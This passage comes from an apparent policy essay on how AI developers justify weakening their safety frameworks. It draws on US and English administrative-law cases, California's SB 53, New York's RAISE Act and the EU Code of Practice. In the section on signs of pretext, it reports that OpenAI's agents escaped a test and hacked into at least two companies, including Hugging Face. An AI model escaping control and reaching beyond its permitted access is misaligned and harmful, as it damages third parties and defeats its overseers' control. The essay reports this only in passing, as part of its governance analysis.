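States that relied on federal permits for wind farms did better. In December 2025 Judge Patti Saris struck down a halt on all new wind permits. She noted in her opinion, available on FindLaw, that states had designed energy policies around wind power, including targets for buying electricity and cutting pollution. The agencies conceded that they had considered only the president's instruction to stop. The Interior Department dropped its appeal in June 2026 without explaining why, according to NationofChange's *Trump’s wind blockade collapses after states force major court retreat* (2026).

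An agency can sometimes justify a new policy by citing only the president's instruction. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the State Department enforce a new passport policy, although a lower court had found that the department ignored people's reliance on the old one. Congress had expressly required the department to follow the president's rules on passports, but it had passed no such law about wind permits.

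### A home for life

When a US agency changes a policy, courts ask whether it considered the people who relied on the old one. English courts can sometimes go further and hold a public authority to its promise, under the doctrine of legitimate expectations.

Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, had lived in hospital for many years. In 1993 she agreed to move to Mardon House, a purpose-built home, because the health authority promised she could stay there for life, according to *Legitimate Expectation* (2001). The authority wanted to close her old hospital and made the same promise to seven other patients, as Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* explains. Five years later it decided to close Mardon House too, saying the home had become unsuitable and unaffordable.

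In 1999 the Court of Appeal upheld an order cancelling the closure. Under the judgment, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Substantive fairness*, a public authority acts unlawfully if breaking its promise would be "so unfair" that it amounts to an abuse of power. The judges themselves weighed the unfairness to Coughlan against the authority's reasons, and found no public interest strong enough to justify breaking the promise. Under the American approach, the authority might have won by showing that it had carefully considered the residents and decided that the money mattered more.

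English courts do not often go this far. The promise in *Coughlan* was unusually strong because the authority had made it to only a few people, it concerned something as important as their home, and keeping it would mainly cost money. A promise must also be clear and free of relevant qualifications. Lord Justice Laws complained in 2005 that the phrase "abuse of power" does not help anyone tell which broken promises are unlawful. *Stuck at a Crossroad* (2021) argues that the central kind of case, at least, can be described fairly clearly.

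The doctrine of legitimate expectation applies to public authorities, but even if it covered AI developers, it would rarely bind them to their safety frameworks. Developers address their frameworks to the whole world and usually say that they may change them. Coughlan's case is a better guide to promises that a developer makes to a few people. If a developer persuaded a small testing group to turn down other work by promising access to every new model before release, breaking that promise would be much harder to justify than revising a public document, even with a good explanation.

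### Who relies on an AI developer

Several groups might act on a developer's safety commitments, and they stand to lose different things:

| Group | What they may have done | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Turned down other jobs | Pay, shares they do not yet own, and the chance to avoid work they object to |
| Customers | Built products around a model because of its safeguards | The cost of testing and switching to another model |
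| Outside evaluators | Hired staff for reviews that the policy promised | Income, and their reputation if they had vouched for the policy |
| Rival developers | Paid to match the commitment | Ground to a competitor that no longer bears the cost |
| Legislators | Regulated lightly, or based a law on the companies' frameworks | Time, since a new law can take years |
| Investors | Bought a stake partly because the policy made a disaster less likely | Money, if the weaker policy leads to one |
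| The public | Usually nothing | Protection from catastrophic harm |

These are possible losses, and a developer would have to find out which are real. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its implied promise to pause, but a person can lose trust without having acted on the promise, and the number who did act on it is disputed. In *Encino*, the trade association told the Department of Labor about the industry's pay plans when the department asked for public comments. AI companies do not have to invite comments, so they may need to ask staff and customers how they have relied on a policy.

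Evaluators deserve attention even though there are few of them. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review of its risk reports is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would signal demand for them. The signal would work by getting people to rely on it, since they would have to raise money and hire experts before any work arrived. If the company then withdrew its commitment, those people would lose out, and others would be less likely to respond to the next one.

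Rivals can protect themselves more easily, because they can weaken their own policies in response. Doing so may keep their losses small, but it increases everyone else's. For example, Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. If the competitor drops those safeguards, this promise requires less of Anthropic.

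Legislators can also respond, but those who held off on regulating because the companies seemed to be managing the risks may need years to pass a law. A developer's models could improve a great deal in that time. Investors probably have the weakest case for special consideration, since many will gain when a developer abandons an expensive promise.

The public has the most at stake but, on the usual definition, no reliance interest. Almost anyone could claim to have relied on a safety framework by not protesting or not demanding stricter laws, but they could say the same about almost any policy, and nobody could check whether it was true.

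English judges considered a similar difficulty in a 2001 case, in which a London council had promised secure housing to homeless families who could not show that they had changed their plans because of the promise. Lord Justice Schiemann thought it would be wrong to disregard their expectation for that reason, because doing so would favour people with the means to act on a promise over people who could only trust it.

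His point is a good reason not to make reliance the only test. A developer that considered only reliance would pay close attention to its engineers and business customers but ignore a family that an engineered virus might kill. The family's claim to an explanation comes from the danger they face, so it doesn't help to pretend that they relied on the policy.

### An engineer with two offers

Suppose an engineer has job offers from two AI developers. One would pay her $500,000 a year. The other would pay $400,000 but has published a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fall behind its models. She takes the second job and tells the recruiter that she chose it because of the commitment. Eighteen months later, the company withdraws the commitment.

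She probably has no contract claim, because her employment agreement does not mention the policy. Promissory estoppel is also unlikely to help much. Her conversation with the recruiter would be useful evidence, but a court might think the policy was not a definite promise to her. Even if she won, she could expect money at most, since a judge is very unlikely to order a company to pause AI development for one employee.

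But she does have a reliance interest. She gave up something valuable because of a public commitment, and the company knew it.

How much she has lost is less obvious. She has earned $150,000 less than she would have at the other company, but she spent those eighteen months working where she wanted to, under the policy she wanted. The commitment was worth having even though the company never had to pause, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. The change affects her from now on. The other job may have gone to someone else, she may forfeit shares if she leaves now, and if she stays, she will help build models under a policy she would not have accepted. If the company had withdrawn the commitment in her first week, she would have received almost nothing in return for the lower salary.

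The company could reduce these losses without keeping the commitment. It could tell staff about the proposal before making a final decision, so that they could argue against it. It could offer them work that the change does not affect, or let those who resign over the change keep some of the shares they would otherwise forfeit. It could also apply the old rule to the model it is already training and the new rule to the next one.

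A highly paid engineer with plenty of other options should not hold up a decision about catastrophic risk, and any serious safety reason should outweigh her interest. If the old commitment made the world less safe, the company should drop it and treat her generously. Considering her position might mean holding a few meetings and giving her some shares.

### "We may revise this policy"

Suppose the last page of the policy had said, "We may revise this policy at any time." The company could argue that the engineer was never entitled to count on the commitment, because she could have read that sentence before she accepted the job and chose to take the risk. The company might have refused to make any commitment without that sentence. English courts would have some sympathy with this argument, since they look for promises without relevant qualifications.

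The engineer could answer that everyone knows agencies can change their policies too. The car dealerships knew the Department of Labor might change its view of overtime, since it had done so before. If the power to revise a policy were enough to defeat reliance, hardly anyone could have a reliance interest, and the Supreme Court would not have asked agencies to consider such interests. In the DACA case, the Court rejected an argument much like the company's.

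The company can reasonably reply that people who rely on an agency know the law requires it to give reasons for changing a policy, but a private company that reserves the right to revise its policy "at any time" has not promised to give reasons or to consider anyone's interests.

However, the company wanted people to act on its commitment. If it hadn't, it could have told them not to choose an employer because of the policy. It would be reluctant to say that, because the policy would then be much less useful for attracting staff.

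The engineer has the better argument, but the clause still weakens her position. She could reasonably expect the company to tell her promptly if the commitment changed and to consider how the change would harm people like her, but not to keep the commitment for her whole career. She could expect more if the clause limited when the company could revise the commitment. For instance, if it allowed a revision only when a rival released a dangerous model, she could fairly count on the commitment until that happened.

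A developer could avoid much of this argument by saying how long a commitment will last. DACA recipients had no guarantee of renewal, but each knew when their current protection would expire, and even Duke let it run until that date. A company could promise to keep a safeguard for two years, or until it had trained its next two models, and to give six months' notice if it did not plan to renew the promise. The engineer could then decide whether two years of that policy were worth $200,000 to her.

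## Stated reasons, real reasons and competition

A developer can give a reason that fits the evidence without being truthful about why it acted. It may have had another motive, or decided first and looked for a justification later. US courts have a rule for each problem when they review government agencies' decisions. They ignore reasons an agency first offers after its decision, and on rare occasions they reject a stated reason because they do not believe it.

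### The managers' shares

The rule against after-the-fact reasons comes from the case *Chenery*. In 1937 the managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility company, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a plan to reorganise it. While the commission considered successive versions, the managers bought preferred shares in the company. The commission eventually approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares in the new company but required the managers to give theirs up for what they had paid plus interest.

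The commission did not accuse the managers of cheating anyone. It said it was applying fairness principles that courts had already established. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The commission could have set a stricter standard of its own but had not.

Appeals courts normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The Supreme Court treated the commission differently because Congress had given the commission the policy choice, and judges who upheld the order for a new reason would be making that choice themselves. So the Court upheld the result only after the commission had reconsidered the matter.

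The Supreme Court applied this rule again in the DACA case. Nine months after Acting Secretary Duke ended the programme, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum with further reasons. The Court refused to consider the new reasons because Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision instead of making her own.

Congress has not given AI developers any policy choices to protect, so that part of the argument does not apply to them. But a reason that a developer thinks of later can show only that its new policy is sensible, not why the developer acted, which people need to know to predict what it will do next. A company that finds a better reason can publish a new decision with its own date, as the commission did.

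### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records and predicted that the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. Government experts expected the census to miss about 6.5 million people as a result, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

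In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Ross's explanation passed the ordinary test because he had considered the bureau's evidence and reasonably found it inconclusive. But the Court sent the decision back, by a vote of 5–4, because the reason he gave seemed "contrived".

The justices could tell because they had an unusually full record. Soon after the lawsuit began, Ross filed a second memorandum, which revealed that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The government then had to hand over more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. These and other evidence showed that:

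- Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights
- his policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale"
- the director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act
- the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself
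- Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department made its request
- the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data

Chief Justice Roberts found nothing improper in any single step. New officials often arrive with plans and ask their staff to find legal support for them. Together, though, the steps did not fit Ross's account of a routine request from another department. The government dropped the question two weeks after the ruling.

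Courts very rarely investigate the motives behind an agency's explanation, because questioning officials about their motives intrudes on another branch of government. They do so only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". An agency may also have unstated reasons, including political ones, and these do not invalidate the reasons it gives.

Justice Thomas thought even this case did not meet that standard. He wrote in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely for pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. He warned that opponents of almost any policy could accuse officials of hiding their motives. Critics can accuse AI companies of the same thing, so his warning applies here too. The concern about intruding on another branch of government does not apply to companies, but critics face a more practical obstacle because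 they cannot make a company hand over its internal documents.

### Is losing ground to rivals a good reason?

Officials sometimes cannot admit their real reason for a decision because the law forbids them to act on it. An AI developer has less need to hide a commercial motive, since companies are legally allowed to act for profit. But when a developer weakens a safeguard and says it would otherwise "lose ground to rivals", it could mean two different things.

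A developer that cites competition could mean that a safeguard is too expensive or drives away too many customers. That may be honest, but it is not a good reason to change a safety framework, because lost revenue has no bearing on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. If an airline stopped inspecting its engines because a cheaper airline had stopped, its passengers would understand the reason and would still be right to worry.

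The developer could also mean that falling behind would make the world more dangerous, perhaps because a less careful company would take the lead. That is the right kind of reason for a safety framework, but it needs evidence.

Even a purely commercial reason is better than a false scientific one. If a company says a test was too expensive, readers know the risk is the same as before and the company has decided to accept more of it. If it says the test was inaccurate, they may wrongly conclude that the risk was never there. Critics should therefore give a company some credit for admitting to commercial pressure, even when they think it made the wrong decision. Otherwise they will encourage it to make up a better-sounding reason next time.

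### "Our rivals won't stop"

The argument against holding back alone depends on several premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the safeguard would put us well behind | Delays and costs so far, and customers who left for a less careful rival |
| Rivals will carry on whatever we do | How they reacted to earlier restraint, and whether they refused to act together |
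| The danger will therefore arrive anyway | Tests of rival models with the same abilities and weaker protections |
| The world is safer with us near the front | Safety practices that rivals copied, or safety research that needed a leading model |
| Nothing milder would keep us there | A comparison with a cheaper safeguard or a temporary suspension |

If the danger will arrive anyway, restraint by one company achieves nothing, and it does harm if that company also makes the world safer by staying near the front.

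Developers can measure the burden that safeguards place on them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after a security breach and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from securing the company's research systems and estimates that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. These figures do not show that OpenAI lost its competitive position. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, yet *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) still places the company at the forefront of AI development. A longer pause might set a developer back much further.

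Many people inside the industry believe that if one company slowed down, its rivals would carry on. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. They know their employers well, but few companies have tried slowing down, so their claim is mostly a prediction.

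Amodei thinks restraint can spread from one company to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. Some independent evidence also suggests that companies copy each other. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks. But companies can copy a report much more easily than they can copy a pause.

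The premise that the danger will arrive anyway is strongest when people can already download a similar model without safeguards. Axios reports that Chinese models with freely available weights are closing the gap with American ones. Even so, a few months' delay could give software companies time to fix flaws before hackers have a better tool for finding them. Restraint might also influence rivals. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the other side is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would want development to resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

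A company is poorly placed to judge whether the world is safer with it among the leading AI developers, because it has an interest in the answer. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the others, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company making this argument should count the acceleration as well as the influence.

Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all end up with weaker safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Several companies can be right that their rivals will not stop, but they cannot all be more careful than the others, so at least some of those who make this argument must be wrong.

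The argument can still be true for the company that really is the most careful. But a company that believes competition forced it to give up a safeguard should say what would let it restore that safeguard, such as a law or a promise from named rivals to adopt the same one. A summary published by Fudan University describes a proposal of this kind, in which leading laboratories in several countries would pause together if each could verify that the others had stopped. A company using its rivals as an excuse would have reason not to make such an offer, because the rivals might accept it.

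### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, in the same revision that dropped persuasion, OpenAI wrote a version of this argument into its Preparedness Framework. If another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also:

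- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

The conditions are better than those in many escape clauses. OpenAI could not use the clause merely because a rival was winning customers, or use it to lower safeguards in secret. Because OpenAI stated the grounds in advance, they would not be after-the-fact reasons, and anyone relying on the framework has been warned.

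However, OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and staying slightly safer than a careless rival may not keep the overall risk from rising. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 80% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If an attacker tries both models and the safeguards fail independently, the attacker has about a 21% chance of getting through at least one. If OpenAI's figure drops to 85%, its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's, but the attacker's chance rises to 32%. But if every attacker who could beat OpenAI's safeguards could also beat the rival's, the chance is 20% either way. OpenAI would need to show which case is closer to the truth.

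OpenAI promises only to acknowledge the change and to share information about whose safeguards are stronger, not to explain the change. It does not say how it would confirm what safeguards a rival uses, which may be hard to find out from public information, or whether it would publish its evidence.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A dangerous rival model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had adjusted its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers should check whether that reasoning depends on what a rival has done.

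Stating the grounds for a change in advance therefore solves only part of the problem. It stops OpenAI from inventing grounds later, but the company would still have to show that the stated grounds applied. OpenAI could also rewrite the framework if the conditions proved inconvenient.

### What a company may keep secret

Some of the evidence for a policy change should stay private because it might help attackers, or because it would reveal training methods or contract terms that rivals could use. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes about its models to protect safety or intellectual property. But a company could use the same exceptions to conceal a poor reason for a change.

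A company can usually explain why it changed a policy without revealing sensitive details. It can say how often testers got past a filter without describing the trick they used. OpenAI published its estimate of the cost of monitoring, which is of little use to a hacker. Neither security nor trade secrets normally justify hiding which promise the company withdrew, or whether the reason was cost, competition or new evidence about the risk.

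Independent evaluators could check the rest. Amodei wants the law to require AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could compare the published reason with emails and memos from before the decision and say publicly whether they matched. This would be the closest equivalent to the documents in the census case, although the evaluators would depend on the company for access.

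The company also needs to keep a record made at the time of the decision. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and a developer could do the same for changes to its framework. It could also publish, on the day of the decision, a digital fingerprint of the internal memo. This short code is calculated from the text and would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. An auditor who later saw the memo could use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

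### Signs of pretext

People without access to a company's internal documents have to look for clues in its public actions and statements. One clue is that the company weakened a safety policy shortly before a launch. But developers release models so often that some changes will fall near a launch by chance. If a company launches a major model every two months, a change made on a random day has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch. The timing is much more suspicious if the new model would have failed the old rule. Anthropic weakened its security standard for insiders just before first applying it, so it was reasonable to ask whether the company could have met the old version. A company may also change a rule innocently, because preparing for a launch exposed a fault in it, and a dated internal record could support that explanation.

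When a company changes its stated reasons, that is another sign that they may not be the real ones, but a company can also have several reasons at once. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face. When OpenAI announced new safeguards in August, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's announcement cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra, so the company was probably not retreating from what Altman had said. It was also tightening its safeguards, so it had little reason to invent an excuse. A company looks much worse if it weakens a safeguard, critics refute its reason, and it gives a new reason without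 reconsidering the decision.

A lack of interest in alternatives can also suggest that the stated reason isn't the real one, as when the Justice Department declined to discuss other sources of citizenship data. If a company says a test takes too long but rejects a faster version that works equally well, it probably has some other objection to the test.

Finally, a reason may be so broad that it would justify any change. A reader can check for this by imagining that the company had done the opposite and seeing whether the reason still fits. In 2025 OpenAI gave a "highly dynamic development landscape" as one of its reasons for updating its framework. That reason would have justified making every safeguard stricter just as well, though OpenAI gave more specific reasons for several of the changes. Competition can also be too broad a reason, because almost every safeguard puts a developer at some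 disadvantage to a rival that goes without it. A developer that drops one safeguard because of competition should be able to explain why it can still keep the others.

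## What the law already requires AI companies to explain

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a reason when they make important changes to certain safety policies. New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep two safety policies and treat only one as the legal document, so these rules cover less than they seem to.

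### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. Legislators did not set the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators before the final vote, calls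 this a "very light-touch approach".

SB 53 requires the framework to cover only catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Political persuasion is not on this list, so even if OpenAI had waited until 2026 to drop persuasion from its framework, SB 53 would probably not have required it to say why.

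A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so a developer could adopt a weaker rule on the first of the month, release a model under it on the second and explain the change on the thirtieth. A prosecutor might argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, since the law penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but the wording doesn't specify which version. A developer must also publish a report with each new model summarising how it followed its framework, so a careful reader might notice the new rule before the developer justifies it.

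### What "material" and "justification" might mean

SB 53 defines neither word. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. A California court could adapt that test by asking what would matter to a reasonable person worried about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's one-footnote revision of May 2025 would probably have been material under that test, even though Anthropic called it minor, because it changed which kinds of thieves the company promised to stop. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, which favours a broad reading.

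But the company is the first to decide whether a change is material. If it decides that a change is not material, it can post the new text without giving reasons.

A "justification" must at least give a reason, so a redline alone would not be enough. The law sets no standard for the quality of that reason and does not require the company to cite evidence, discuss alternatives or consider people who relied on the old version. A sentence about keeping up with a fast-moving field might satisfy it.

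Judges could in principle require more. The Administrative Procedure Act barely addresses how agencies should explain a change of policy, and courts developed the change-in-position doctrine from the words "arbitrary" and "capricious". But this took decades of lawsuits by people whom agencies had harmed. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so judges may see very few cases.

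The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to the committee's analysis, but legislators removed both to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Several violations could cost more than $1 million, but a company this size would mainly fear the embarrassment.

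### False reasons

SB 53 guards better against dishonest reasons than against ones that lack detail. It bans "materially false or misleading" claims by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

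Suppose a developer drops a test for biological weapons because its executives think the test is too slow, but says the test was inaccurate. That looks like a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the developer had said the test was too slow, the reason would have been poor, but giving it would not have broken any rule.

Proving that a reason is false usually takes inside information, as in the census case. SB 53 helps a little because it protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Legislators removed contractors from these protections.

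A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the public justification with the original.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the measures might be needed anyway. The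 measures could make models safer, but they would not make companies explain their policy changes any better.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have the same duty to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, which could specify what a justification must contain. SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

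Congress could override both laws. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the bill because it would displace a lot of state law.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

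Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company that updates its framework must write a changelog describing how and why it did so, with a version number and a date. This applies to every update, so the company must give a reason even for a change it considers immaterial. It must send the updated framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. It has to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

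Unlike California's arrangement, this one has a reader who can ask questions. Stiglitz's experiments suggested that having to give reasons improves behaviour mainly when someone reviews those reasons. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of one quarter's revenue at the latest rate would be about $510 million. But bystanders may never see the reasons, so they have to trust the AI Office to notice a bad one.

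European rules have also brought persuasion back into one of OpenAI's documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for California and the EU, lists four systemic risks. One is "harmful manipulation", which includes using models to interfere in elections. The framework sets three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for this one. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues, much as it did when it dropped persuasion in 2025, that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

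### One framework for the law and another for everything else

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said this document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

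OpenAI made the same division on May 28, 2026. It named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a separate framework for the EU. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under section 7 of OpenAI's compliance framework, several senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI promises to record the changes and its justifications in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. It takes the words "material" and "justification" from the law but doesn't define them.

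Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will want that framework to contain only promises the company is sure to keep. A separate policy lets the company make more ambitious promises, which the lawyer would want to delete if the law covered them too.

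Mowshowitz summarises complaints from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53. Calvin criticised Anthropic as the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and said it contained nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than legislators passed.

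Calvin's complaint shows how little SB 53 requires. A developer must describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, but the description need not include a firm promise. Similarly, OpenAI's compliance framework sets out levels of dangerous capability but attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that keep risk "acceptable". OpenAI could probably withdraw its firmer promise about "Critical" models from the Preparedness Framework without changing the compliance framework.

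### Does weakening the voluntary policy trigger a duty?

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would ensure such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it removed the implied promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic made the change openly, but if SB 53 doesn't cover the voluntary policy, the law didn't require it to give a reason.

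The law arguably applies to a safety policy even if the company calls it voluntary. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description well. The legislature also noted in its findings that the major developers had already been publishing "frontier AI frameworks" voluntarily, by which it must have meant documents like this one.

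The companies can answer that SB 53 requires "a" framework covering ten subjects, and that they have published one. The law allows developers to write other safety documents, and treating all of them as binding would discourage developers from writing them. The companies seem more likely to win, although an Attorney General could make a serious case for the other reading.

A company may also make it unclear where its legal framework ends. OpenAI writes in its compliance framework that this document and its Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions. If OpenAI removed a layer of review from that appendix, it would have trouble arguing that it hadn't changed its legal framework.

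SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. If OpenAI secretly stopped following part of the Preparedness Framework but left the text on its website, readers would get a false impression of its safeguards, and the ban might well apply. The company could avoid the problem by deleting the passage. So the law discourages developers from displaying voluntary promises they have abandoned, but probably doesn't require them to explain why they removed one.

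The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI has had a much better answer to that kind of complaint since May 2026, when it named a different document as the one it follows under SB 53. If the Midas Project was right about the earlier period, replacing one framework with the other was itself a material modification. The closest thing to a justification for that change would then be OpenAI's announcement, which says only that the new document explains how the company's practices fit the new laws.

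Other clear examples of a justification under SB 53 are hard to find. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company regards that policy as voluntary.

### Promises to customers

Older laws against deception apply to all of a company's public statements, whatever the company calls them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies, which, like safety policies, are promises that companies write themselves and can revise.

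One of those cases involved a change of policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The company settled with the FTC in 2004. In 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms could be unfair or deceptive.

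The comparison with safety frameworks is closest when the customer has already paid. If a hospital buys a year's access to a model because the developer promises to test every update for dangerous behaviour, and the developer stops testing in the third month without telling anyone, the hospital is in much the same position as Gateway's customers. Someone who signs up after the change has a weaker complaint, unless the old promise is still on the website.

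A safety framework might count as commercial speech even if its developer argues that it is a statement of corporate policy and not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own business. The case settled the next year. California voters later limited private lawsuits of this kind to people who had lost money or property, although public prosecutors can still bring them.

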